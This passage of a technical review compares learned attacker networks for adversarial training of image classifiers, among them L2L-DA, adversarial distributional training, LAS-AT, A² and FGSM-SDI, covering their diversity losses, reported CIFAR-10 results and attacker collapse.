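$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(h(x_n+\delta_n),\,h(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

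Here δ_n and δ_n' are two perturbations from the same batch of B, both applied to image x_n, and d is a distance. The generator minimizes L_d plus a loss for failing to fool the classifier, with equal weights. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses nearly the same term but compares every pair of perturbations in the batch. Both methods freeze the classifier, so their results can't show whether varied perturbations make better training data.

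### L2L-DA

Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, brought a random input into joint training. Their attacker, known as L2L-DA, receives the image, the classifier's loss gradient and a random vector. The program applies the same network repeatedly, adding each output to the perturbation so far. In outline, one step is

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(t)}+s\,G_\phi\big(x+\delta^{(t)},\;\nabla_x\text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),y),\;z\big)\Big)$$

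where s is the step size. A diversity loss keeps the network from ignoring z. The settings in Jang and colleagues' code name its weight after the diversity-sensitive GAN, which suggests that it is the distance ratio given above.

The code applies the network ten times and uses a random vector of eight numbers and a step size of 0.25, apparently measured as a fraction of the budget. At that size, the attacker can move a pixel from one limit to the other in eight steps, which Jiang and colleagues' two-step attacker can't do. The repeated steps make L2L-DA a much stronger attack than a single application would, but they need about as many classifier gradients as 10-step PGD.

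The diversity weight is 0.02 for MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. This 25-fold range suggests that anyone using the method on a new dataset would have to search for a suitable weight.

On CIFAR-10, the L2L-DA classifier had 78.91% clean accuracy, according to its authors' figures as Baytaş and Deb list them. Its accuracy was 45.77% under FGSM, 39.69% under 10-step PGD, 38.39% under 100-step PGD and 37.75% under 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Jiang and colleagues' two-step classifier reached 52.12% under 100-step PGD, but the two sets of figures don't show which attacker is better, because the classifiers differ greatly in size. The L2L-DA code trains a ResNet-20, which has about 0.27 million weights, while Jiang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 has about 46 million, and larger classifiers usually gain more from adversarial training.

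Jang and colleagues also used test-set accuracy to decide when to stop training, which makes their reported figures somewhat too high. They conclude that training against their attacker, L2L-DA, gives more robust classifiers than training against earlier generators that produce one deterministic perturbation in a single pass. The comparison does not separate the effect of L2L-DA's additional steps from that of its random input.

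The L2L-DA attacker seems to be weaker than 10-step PGD. When Xiong and Hsieh ran it for ten steps against a PGD-trained wide residual network, the network kept 48.46% accuracy, compared with 46.64% under 10-step PGD. The attacker was also weaker against a classifier trained with L2L-DA, so unfamiliarity with the target doesn't explain the result. If L2L-DA helps the classifier more than PGD does, the benefit has to come from the variety of the perturbations rather than their strength, but Xiong and Hsieh found no such benefit when they retrained the method.

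### Searching for a distribution

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, built variety into the training objective. For each image, the inner maximization looks for a probability distribution p_i over the allowed perturbations instead of a single perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{p_i}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[\text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}$$

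$$H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[\log p(\delta)\big]$$

H is the entropy, which is larger for distributions that are more spread out, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the objective reduces to ordinary adversarial training. An average of losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the perturbation with the largest loss.

With the entropy term, and no limit on the shape of p, the best distribution has a simple form:

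$$p^*(\delta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)/\lambda\big)$$

For example, suppose there are three possible perturbations, with losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the attacker picks the first 73% of the time, the second 27% of the time and the third almost never. At λ = 0.01, it nearly always picks the first. At λ = 1, the probabilities are 47%, 43% and 10%, so a tenth of the training goes to a weak perturbation. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea in a method called ATENT, which is more likely to sample perturbed images that have a high loss and are close to the original.

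Dong and colleagues set the entropy weight λ to 0.01. Their formula sums the entropy over all 3,072 color values, so doubling the spread of every value would raise the objective as much as 21 extra units of cross-entropy loss. The entropy term would then outweigh the cross-entropy, and the attacker would produce something close to random noise. Their learned distributions are strong attacks, so the code probably averages the entropy over the color values instead of summing it.

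The program holds the best distribution fixed while it updates the classifier, as PGD training does with its perturbations. Dong and colleagues justify this by extending Danskin's theorem. Their result holds if the search finds the exact maximum and the probability densities are bounded and don't change too abruptly.

### Passing gradients through random samples

To improve a distribution by gradient steps, the program has to know how the loss on a random sample depends on the distribution's parameters. Dong and colleagues use the reparameterization trick, which treats the randomness as an outside input. For each color value, they compute

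$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim N(0,1)$$

The parameters μ and σ set the center and spread, and r is standard Gaussian noise. Once the program has drawn r, δ is an ordinary smooth function of μ and σ. If g is the loss gradient with respect to that color value, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\mu}=\epsilon\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\sigma}=r\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\mu}$$

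These formulas also show how the perturbations lose variety without the entropy term. Take μ = σ = 0.5, a positive g that is the same everywhere, and two samples, r = 1 and r = −1. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at the first sample and 1 at the second. The average gradient for μ is 0.71εg, which moves the center toward the upper limit. The average gradient for σ is (0.42 − 1)εg/2 = −0.29εg, which shrinks the spread. Repeated steps push the whole distribution into a corner of the allowed cube.

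The entropy term works against both movements. For each color value, it contributes

$$\log\sigma+\log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)$$

plus terms that don't depend on μ or σ. The first logarithm rewards a larger spread. The second falls without limit as δ approaches ±ε, so it keeps the samples away from the limits. This costs some attack strength when the worst perturbation lies in a corner, but it also keeps tanh out of its flat regions.

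### Three ways to represent the distribution

The most direct variant fits a separate μ and σ for each color value in each image. For each batch, the program takes seven gradient steps on these parameters, averaging the gradient over five random samples at each step. That makes 35 gradients per image, compared with seven for Dong and colleagues' PGD training baseline. This variant trains no attacker network and fits the parameters from scratch for every batch.

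The amortized explicit variant replaces the separate fits with a shared network that outputs μ and σ for each image. Following Jiang and colleagues' finding that an image alone is not enough, Dong and colleagues also give the network two loss gradients, one at the clean image and one at its FGSM-perturbed version. The network has three residual blocks and, by its listed layer sizes, roughly 13 million weights. Training needs only one random sample per image and updates the classifier and attacker together.

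In the implicit variant, the network receives 64 random numbers along with the image and the gradients, and directly outputs a perturbation. The resulting distribution can have almost any shape, whereas the explicit variants sample each color value's noise independently. However, the program can't compute the distribution's density, so it can't compute its entropy either.

Dong and colleagues replace the entropy with a lower bound that a third network, q, helps to estimate:

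$$H\big(p_\phi(\delta\mid x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q\big(z\mid G_\phi(x,z)\big)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The network q predicts z, the attacker's random input, from the perturbation. If the perturbation doesn't depend on z, q can do no better than chance. The bound therefore acts as a diversity loss, but it rewards perturbations that reveal z even if they are close together. An attacker could in principle encode z in tiny pixel changes that q detects but that have no effect on the classifier.

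### CIFAR-10 results by variant

Dong and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if the classifier withstands all six attacks in their test suite: the three in the table, FGSM, PGD with momentum, and an attack that moves an image's internal features toward those of images from other classes.

| Training perturbations from | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner | All six attacks |
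|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 49.40% | 50.23% | 48.26% |
| Distribution fitted per image | 86.89% | 52.18% | 51.69% | 52.49% | 50.56% |
| Amortized explicit distribution | 87.82% | 51.95% | 51.26% | 51.75% | 50.04% |
| Amortized implicit distribution | 88.00% | 52.28% | 51.23% | 52.65% | 49.81% |

Compared with the per-image version, the amortized versions are 0.5 and 0.8 points less accurate under all six attacks combined and about a point more accurate on clean images. Under the combined attacks, the three versions rank in the same order on CIFAR-100, with 27.13%, 26.87% and 26.80%, and on SVHN. Dong and colleagues attribute the small loss in accuracy under attack, an amortization gap, to the limited capacity of the shared network. The implicit distribution is more flexible than the explicit one, but this brought no visible benefit. More flexible explicit distributions,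 such as normalizing flows, would also fit the framework, but Dong and colleagues left them for later work.

The combined test is useful because some defenses do well only against familiar attacks. A classifier trained by feature scattering, a method that perturbs a whole batch at once, had 68.81% accuracy under PGD-100 but 37.45% under the feature attack. None of the distribution-trained classifiers had a comparable gap. They were also more accurate under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, than under the white-box attacks. This makes severe gradient masking unlikely, although Dong and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

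A better PGD baseline shrinks the gain, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' results. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on WRN-34-10 with the training settings of Rice and colleagues, who had tuned weight decay and early stopping. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 54.20% for PGD training, 55.01% for the per-image distribution, 54.58% for the amortized explicit one and 54.43% for the implicit one. The amortized versions' lead over PGD training fell from nearly 2 points to less than half a point, small enough to be noise. Their clean accuracy was still about a point higher.

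The gains were larger with the TRADES objective. At two settings of its trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, the three variants improved accuracy under the combined attacks by 1 to 3 points. Clean accuracy also rose in all six comparisons, so the gains did not come simply from trading clean accuracy for robustness. At the setting that favors clean accuracy, the amortized explicit variant even beat the per-image one, 50.78% to 49.05%.

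### Separating variety from attack strength

A varied attacker may help only because it is stronger, so the most informative comparisons use attackers of roughly equal strength. Dong and colleagues come closest to this by comparing their distributions with PGD. All four of their attacks were about equally strong against the PGD-trained classifier. Its accuracy was 50.03% under 20-step PGD, 49.97% under the per-image distribution, and 50.46% and 50.36% under the amortized versions, which were retrained against the frozen classifier.

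However, the distributions produced more varied perturbations than PGD did. On 100 test images, the average straight-line distance between two perturbations of the same image was 1.95 for samples from the distribution and 1.56 for PGD runs from different random starts. If every color value were changed by the maximum allowed amount, up or down, these distances would mean that two sampled perturbations differ on about 31% of the values and two PGD perturbations on about 20%. Perturbations that were equally strong but more varied gave more robust classifiers, which supports the claim that variety helps.

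The attacks were similarly strong in this test, but they may not have been during training. The per-image attack used 20 steps and ten samples in the test, compared with seven steps and five samples during training, and the generators were retrained against a fixed classifier rather than a changing one. Dong and colleagues measured the distances on an undefended classifier, so the perturbations may have been more or less varied during robust training. The per-image version also used five times as many gradients as the PGD baseline. A fairer control would give PGD five random starts for each image and train on all of the results.

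In a more controlled comparison, Dong and colleagues trained the amortized explicit version with the entropy weight λ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Raising λ generally increased entropy and made the classifier more robust, but robustness fell when λ became too large. This is good evidence that the entropy term helps, but not that variety is the reason. The term also keeps tanh away from its flat regions, where gradients are small, so the gain may have come from the attacker learning better.

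They also trained a single-perturbation attacker with the same generator and classifier architectures, following Jiang and colleagues' method. Dong and colleagues had been unable to reproduce the results that Jiang and colleagues reported, so they used their own training settings:

| Attacker network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single perturbation | 88.15% | 65.50% | 48.55% | 47.14% | 49.22% |
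| Amortized explicit distribution | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.95% | 51.26% | 51.75% |
| Amortized implicit distribution | 88.00% | 64.89% | 52.28% | 51.23% | 52.65% |

The single-perturbation classifier did best under FGSM and worst under every longer attack. This fits the argument for variety, because a classifier that sees only one perturbation per image can adapt to that perturbation and stay vulnerable to others. The difference of about 4 points under PGD-100 is too large to dismiss easily. Still, Dong and colleagues don't report how strong the single-perturbation attacker was. If it had learned poorly in their settings, the distribution-trained classifiers would have done better whether or not variety mattered.

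Other results suggest that variety alone does little. When Wang and Yu compared generators, the label-fed attacker, which has only ten patterns at a time, gave slightly better robustness than the noise-fed one. Baytaş and Deb's noise-fed generator kept its variety throughout training, yet their classifier was only 27.54% accurate under 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

A high diversity score can be a sign that an attack has stopped being useful for training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested whether varied perturbations prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. It computed two perturbations for the same image and classifier, and defined diversity as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Plain FGSM scores zero because it always produces the same perturbation, while FGSM with a random start scores above zero. Several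 versions of the random-start method had almost the same diversity until overfitting began, when diversity jumped to nearly 1, meaning the two perturbations were almost at right angles. The classifier's gradients had probably become so erratic that different starting points led to perturbations in unrelated directions.

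## Networks that choose the settings of a gradient attack

Some methods keep PGD or FGSM and train a network only to choose the attack's settings, such as its budget, step size, number of steps or starting point. The classifier's gradient still supplies the direction, so the attack usually remains usable even if the network chooses poorly. This design is more cautious than training a network to output the perturbation itself, or every step toward it, because a badly trained network of that kind can produce very weak attacks.

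### LAS-AT: attack settings for each image

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls a combination of PGD settings an attack strategy and trains a strategy network to pick one for each image. The strategy network is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and receives only the clean image. It outputs a probability for each option of three settings: the budget (3 to 15), the step size (1 to 6) and the number of steps (3 to 15). The budget and step size are on the 0–255 pixel scale. If all the options are whole numbers, there are 13 × 6 × 13 = 1,014 strategies. The program samples a strategy from these probabilities, runs PGD with it, and trains the classifier on the perturbed image.

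The weakest attack that the strategy network can choose takes three steps of size 1 within a budget of 3, so the network can't switch the attack off altogether. The largest budget is 15, nearly twice the 8 that Jia and colleagues use for testing. Because the budget varies, LAS-AT changes the set of perturbations that the classifier has to resist, as well as approximating the usual inner maximization.

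### Learning from discrete choices

The other attacker networks learn by passing the classifier's loss gradient back through the perturbation. That fails here because the number of PGD steps is an integer, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. Jia and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning that needs only a reward for each choice the network tries.

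Let p_φ(a|x) be the probability of strategy a for image x, and R(a) the reward. The strategy network tries to maximize the average reward:

$$J(\phi)=\sum_a p_\phi(a\mid x)\,R(a)$$

With the classifier held fixed, the reward of a given strategy doesn't depend on φ, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

$$\nabla_\phi J=\sum_a p_\phi(a\mid x)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_\phi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(a\mid x)\big]$$

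The right-hand side is an average over sampled strategies, so the program can estimate it from the one strategy it tried on each image, without differentiating through PGD.

The estimate is noisy. Suppose strategy A has a reward of 2, strategy B has a reward of 1, and the network currently picks each half the time. With a softmax output, and before multiplying by the learning rate, trying A changes A's score by 2 × 0.5 = +1, and trying B changes it by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average change of +0.25 is correct, but half of the updates go the wrong way. Subtracting the average reward of 1.5 first would make the change +0.25 in both cases. This correction is common in reinforcement learning, but the update formula in LAS-AT doesn't include it.

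### The three terms of the reward

The reward is

$$R=L_1+2L_2+4L_3$$

The first term is the familiar one, the classifier's loss on the perturbed image:

$$L_1=\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_a),y\big)$$

On its own, this term favors large budgets, since more room for the perturbation can't lower the highest loss within reach. The other two terms measure whether the perturbed image is good training material. The program makes a trial copy of the classifier and updates it by one gradient step on the perturbed image:

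$$\hat\theta=\theta-\lambda\nabla_\theta L_1$$

It then attacks the copy with ordinary PGD, using ten steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, and also runs the clean image through it:

$$L_2=-\text{loss}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}),y\big),\qquad L_3=-\text{loss}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x),y\big)$$

L₂ is high when training on the strategy's perturbation leaves the copy robust to a standard attack, and L₃ is high when the copy still does well on clean images. These terms are appealing because they reward an attack for its effect on training, not just for its strength. But a single gradient step barely changes a classifier, so the differences in L₂ and L₃ between strategies are probably small compared with the noise in the policy gradient.

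The classifier minimizes only L₁, while the strategy network maximizes all three terms, so the usual saddle-point reasoning doesn't apply. Jia and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is small, but their theorem assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the strategy network's weights, which isn't realistic for a ResNet-18.

Computing L₂ takes a second PGD attack, so updating the strategy network often is slow. With a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, updating it at every classifier update took 1,378 minutes, compared with 261 for PGD training. Jia and colleagues chose one strategy update per 40 classifier updates, which took 365 minutes. (Their text reverses this ratio, which doesn't fit the training times.) Accuracy under 10-step PGD was between 53.5% and 54.3% at all five intervals they tried, so the strategy network doesn't seem to need frequent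 updates.

### What LAS-AT gains

Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to three existing training methods: standard PGD training with early stopping, TRADES, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the classifier's weights as well as its inputs. They used WRN-34-10 as the classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the smaller PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. All tests used a budget of 8/255.

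| Dataset | Training method | Fixed settings: clean | Fixed settings: AutoAttack | LAS-AT: clean | LAS-AT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 85.17% | 51.69% | 86.23% | 53.58% |
| | TRADES | 85.72% | 53.40% | 85.24% | 54.15% |
| | AWP | 85.57% | 53.90% | 87.74% | 55.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 60.89% | 27.86% | 61.80% | 29.03% |
| | TRADES | 58.61% | 25.94% | 60.62% | 28.12% |
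| | AWP | 60.38% | 28.86% | 64.89% | 30.77% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 43.98% | 13.78% | 44.86% | 16.74% |
| | TRADES | 39.16% | 12.32% | 41.38% | 14.08% |
| | AWP | 41.48% | 17.34% | 45.26% | 18.42% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all nine comparisons, and clean accuracy rose in eight. These gains are more convincing than those of the gradient-fed attackers because the baselines are reasonably strong. Under AutoAttack, the standard CIFAR-10 baseline is only half a percentage point less accurate than Pang and colleagues' well-tuned PGD training.

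The source of the gains is less clear. With a ResNet-18 classifier, PGD training reached 53.15% accuracy under 10-step PGD. The strategy network raised this to 53.88% when its reward was L₁ alone and to 54.29% with all three terms, so more than half of the gain came without the two new terms. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 49.06% with L₁ alone, 49.34% with L₁ and L₂, 49.20% with L₁ and L₃, and 49.89% with all three. These differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the order of some of the results.

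The choice of budgets could matter more. Early in training, the strategy network spread its choices over the whole range from 3 to 15, but by the end a few large values dominated. Jia and colleagues see this as an automatic progression from easy to hard examples. The LAS-AT classifier probably also finished its training on perturbations larger than 8, while the PGD baseline was never trained on any that large. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger budget late in training, which doesn't require a strategy network.

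When random search and two automatic tuning methods chose settings from the same ranges, the resulting classifiers were less robust than LAS-AT's under every attack, which suggests that the learned choices add some robustness. LAS-AT also beat three hand-designed schedules that move from weak to strong attacks, with 55.61% accuracy under PGD-20 against 49.86% for the best of them. This comparison is much less convincing, because the schedules' figures come from an earlier paper and the PGD baseline listed alongside them is the 45.8% from 2017. The most useful control would be a fixed schedule that gives every image LAS-AT's average budget at each stage.

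### A²: assembling an attack step by step

The method of Xu and colleagues, A², keeps the budget at 8/255 and chooses what kind of step to take each time. The attack is a chain of cells, normally ten, each of which makes two choices. The first is one of seven operations:

- a step along the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM
- a step along the gradient itself
- either of these with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients
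- Gaussian noise
- uniform noise
- no change

The second is a step size, a blend of five values from η down to η/10,000, where η is either 2/255 or 8/255. Ten cells allow 7¹⁰ sequences of operations, about 282 million. Ordinary 10-step PGD is the sequence that takes a sign step in every cell. FGSM with a random start is the sequence that adds noise in the first cell, takes one sign step in the second, and changes nothing in the other eight.

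Unlike LAS-AT, A² has no guaranteed minimum attack strength, because its selector could choose "no change" ten times. The selector is trained to maximize the classifier's loss, which discourages that choice.

To choose an operation, each cell uses attention, a mechanism that compares one vector with several others. The cell multiplies the current loss gradient g by a learned matrix W to get a shorter vector, then takes its dot product with a learned vector k_o for each operation o:

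$$e_o=(Wg)\cdot k_o$$

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The step sizes have their own scores. Because the network takes the gradient as input, its choice can change as soon as the classifier does, which isn't true of LAS-AT's strategy network.

Step sizes are easy to train because the cell can blend them, weighting each value by its softmax output. But if the weights are 0.7 on η/100 and 0.3 on η, the result is about 0.31η, nearly all of it from the larger value despite its smaller weight. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a temperature of 0.1 before the softmax. In this example, the weight on η drops to about 0.0002 and the step becomes 0.0102η, close to the higher-scoring value of η/100. They also rescale the gradient steps to the same length as a sign step, since the raw gradient's entries are usually around a thousandth.

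Operations are harder, since a cell applies only one and a random draw blocks the gradient. Xu and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\gamma=\text{softmax}\big((e+\kappa)/\tau\big)$$

Here κ is a vector of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, γ puts all its weight on one operation, chosen with the probability that the softmax of e assigns to it. This is the reparameterization trick, also used in the distributional attacks of Dong and colleagues, and it lets the loss gradient reach the scores.

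This gives the selector more information than REINFORCE does. LAS-AT's update uses only how well the sampled strategy performed, whereas A²'s uses an estimate of how the loss would respond to a change in each score. The "no change" operation extends this to the number of steps, since skipping cells has the effect of a shorter attack. The estimate is approximate when τ is above zero, but one random draw per image worked about as well as two or five. The selector takes one gradient step after each classifier update.

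For WRN-34-10, the selector has 7.9 million weights, or 17% as many as the classifier. The extra computation is modest. A 10-step attack took 158 seconds with A² and 147 with PGD, and an epoch of AWP training took 970 seconds with A² and 920 without it. Choosing "no change" saves no time, because the program still computes a gradient in every cell.

### A² against PGD with the same number of steps

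Xu and colleagues first trained A² against four published robust classifiers, which they kept fixed. With η = 8/255, the 10-step version lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than 10-step PGD, which made it about as strong as PGD-20. The 20-step version narrowly beat PGD-100 on all four classifiers, leaving the weakest with 53.24% accuracy compared with 53.28% under PGD-100. The selector needed 10 to 20 epochs of training to reach these results. Its nearly random early choices were much less effective, so the attack's strength depends on what the selector learns as well as on the list of operations.

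A² strengthens the attack much less than changing the loss function does, and A² doesn't choose the loss. On the same four classifiers, switching from PGD-20 to an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points, while switching to 20 steps of A² lowered it by 0.2 to 0.5. Xu and colleagues plan to add the loss to the settings A² chooses, which seems like the right priority.

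The cleanest comparison of A² with PGD in adversarial training uses PreActResNet-18 and ten attack steps for both methods. At the best point in training, replacing PGD with A² raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 53.36% to 56.76% on SVHN, from 52.79% to 52.96% on CIFAR-10, and from 27.22% to 28.14% on CIFAR-100. By the last epoch, however, the CIFAR-100 classifier trained with A² was half a percentage point worse than the one trained with PGD.

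The results on CIFAR-10 are better with the larger WRN-34-10. MART is a training method that puts more weight on images the classifier gets wrong.

| Training method | PGD: clean | PGD: PGD-20 | PGD: AutoAttack | A²: clean | A²: PGD-20 | A²: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 52.68% | 47.04% | 84.54% | 54.68% | 48.36% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% | 85.54% | 59.84% | 55.03% |
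| MART | 84.17% | 57.88% | 51.10% | 84.53% | 59.57% | 52.38% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 58.14% | 54.04% | 87.54% | 59.50% | 54.86% |

The first row is weak evidence because its baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues' well-tuned PGD training scores nearly 4 points higher under AutoAttack than A² does in that row. The TRADES row is stronger evidence because its 55.03% is also above the 53.80% that Pang and colleagues reached after retuning TRADES, with about the same clean accuracy. A larger perturbation might explain LAS-AT's gain, but it can't explain this one because A² stays within the test budget.

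It is less clear that the choice of operations has to differ from image to image. In the first cell, A² mostly chose gradient steps and some noise, and soon dropped the momentum operations, which have no earlier gradient to carry over. In the last cell, its choices were varied early in training and shifted toward momentum later. On SVHN, it tended to choose momentum without the sign function and rarely chose "no change". These patterns are regular enough that a fixed recipe for each dataset might capture much of the benefit, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

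### A learned starting point for FGSM

FGSM with a random start takes its one gradient at an arbitrary point in the ε-ball. In a method called FGSM-SDI, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, use a small generator to choose that point. It consists of a convolutional layer, a residual block and a second convolutional layer, roughly 80,000 weights in all if the block has the usual two convolutions. The input has six channels, three for the image and three for the sign of the loss gradient at the clean image, which we can write as s:

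$$\eta=\epsilon\,G_\phi(x,s),\qquad \delta=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\eta+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is the starting perturbation, with entries between −ε and ε. The FGSM step that follows is large enough to cancel any starting value that opposes it. Suppose ε is 8 and the gradient at the starting point is positive for some pixel. The step adds 8, so a start of +3 leads to 11, which the projection clips to 8, and a start of −3 leads to 5. No start within the budget can make the final perturbation of that pixel negative. A generator that outputs zeros gives plain FGSM, so in the worst case the attack has all the known problems of a single-step attack.

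The generator is trained to raise the same loss that the classifier is trained to lower. When clipping sets a pixel's perturbation to ε, a small change in the generator's starting perturbation doesn't affect the result, so no gradient comes back from that pixel. The generator therefore learns only from pixels where its starting perturbation and the FGSM step have opposite signs.

Jia and colleagues update the generator once for every 20 classifier updates. They were surprised that updating it more often made the classifier less robust. Taking several generator steps at each update helped, but they don't explain why the two changes had opposite effects.

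### Catastrophic overfitting and what prevents it

The main tests use a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, trained for 110 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD, and "last" is the final checkpoint. The gradient count excludes the pass that updates the classifier's weights.

| Training attack | Input gradients per image | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
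|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 73.81% | 37.07% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, generator receives image only | 1 | 73.34% | 36.72% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, generator receives gradient only | 2 | 86.08% | 44.26% | 44.26% |
| 2-step PGD | 2 | 86.28% | 44.47% | 44.14% |
| 4-step PGD | 4 | 86.15% | 45.11% | 44.60% |
| FGSM, generator receives both | 2 | 84.86% | 48.50% | 47.91% |
| 10-step PGD | 10 | 82.32% | 48.68% | 48.93% |

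With a random start, catastrophic overfitting began after about 70 epochs. The image-only generator didn't prevent it, but every attack with two or more gradients did, including plain 2-step PGD. The second gradient, not the generator, therefore seems to be what prevents it.

The generator seems to account for the extra robustness. When the generator receives only the gradient, the classifier does about as well as with 2-step PGD. Adding the image raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 points, above that of 4-step PGD, which uses twice as many gradients. Of the three methods, this one gives the clearest evidence that a network has learned something useful about images. Clean accuracy also falls by just over a point, so a small part of the gain may come from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

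Jia and colleagues credit the variety of the starting points, which can take any value within the budget, while each step of 2-step PGD has a fixed size. Another possible reason is that their attack was stronger, since its perturbations fooled the classifier more often than those of 2-step PGD in the later part of training.

The method also comes close to 10-step PGD training in other experiments. On WRN-34-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.17%, compared with 51.67% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100 it was 25.23% against 25.48%, and on Tiny ImageNet 17.00% against 16.00%. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by 3 percentage points by the end of training, so the method still needed early stopping there. On the full ImageNet dataset at a budget of 8, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21.61%, compared with 21.17% for PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training with a random start.

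### Whether the generator is necessary

Much the same research group soon found a way to choose starting points with less computation. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) store information from each image's earlier perturbations and use it to initialize FGSM, which takes memory but no additional gradient. They also add a regularizer that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs at the starting point and at the finished perturbation. With the same ResNet-18, this gave 49.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the generator achieved, but clean accuracy was 3 points lower.

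Most of that comes from the regularizer. Without it, stored starts gave 43.99%, while even random starts gave 46.80% with it. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, compared the starting points without a regularizer. The best random start had 42.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best stored start 43.26%, and the generator, which has the advantage of a second gradient, 47.91%. For their own method, Jia and colleagues used a random start to save time and focused on the regularizer instead.

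Later work seems to have followed them. Pan and Yao (2026) retrained over twenty fast methods under identical settings in *FastAT Benchmark*, and none of the methods they list uses a learned generator. Training with stored starts reached 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, within one percentage point of 10-step PGD training with averaged weights.

### Recent successors

The learned strategy has at least one direct successor. *ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha et al., 2025) trains a strategy network for self-supervised adversarial training, in which the classifier must learn robust features without labels. Researchers usually choose the PGD settings by hand there too. The strategy network finds settings for each image by trying options and gradually favoring those that work.

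Other researchers also vary the settings, but by rule. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026) argues against a fixed budget because networks of different sizes end up with very different gaps between clean and robust accuracy, and because the attack doesn't get stronger as the classifier becomes more robust. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the classifier's confidence and adjusts each image's budget from a base of 8/255 according to its rank. *SORA* (2026) describes a group of single-step methods that adjust the step size during training. Rules of this kind adapt to the classifier immediately and have no weights to train, so they are the baseline that a strategy network now has to beat.

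## Unstable training and attacker collapse

An attacker network that generates perturbations directly has no working attack to fall back on if it learns badly. Its perturbations can become weak, repetitive or outdated, which is called attacker collapse. The classifier's loss then keeps falling as it trains on them, just as it would if the classifier were becoming robust. Part of the problem comes from how the attacker and classifier respond to each other, and it occurs even in a two-player game with only two numbers.

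### Two players circling a solution

Suppose one player picks x to make a product small, and the other picks y to make it large:

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy$$

The saddle point is (0, 0). Jiang and colleagues use this game to illustrate why adversarial training can fail to converge. The gradient is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y, so if both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time,

$$x'=x-0.1y,\qquad y'=y+0.1x$$

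When we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

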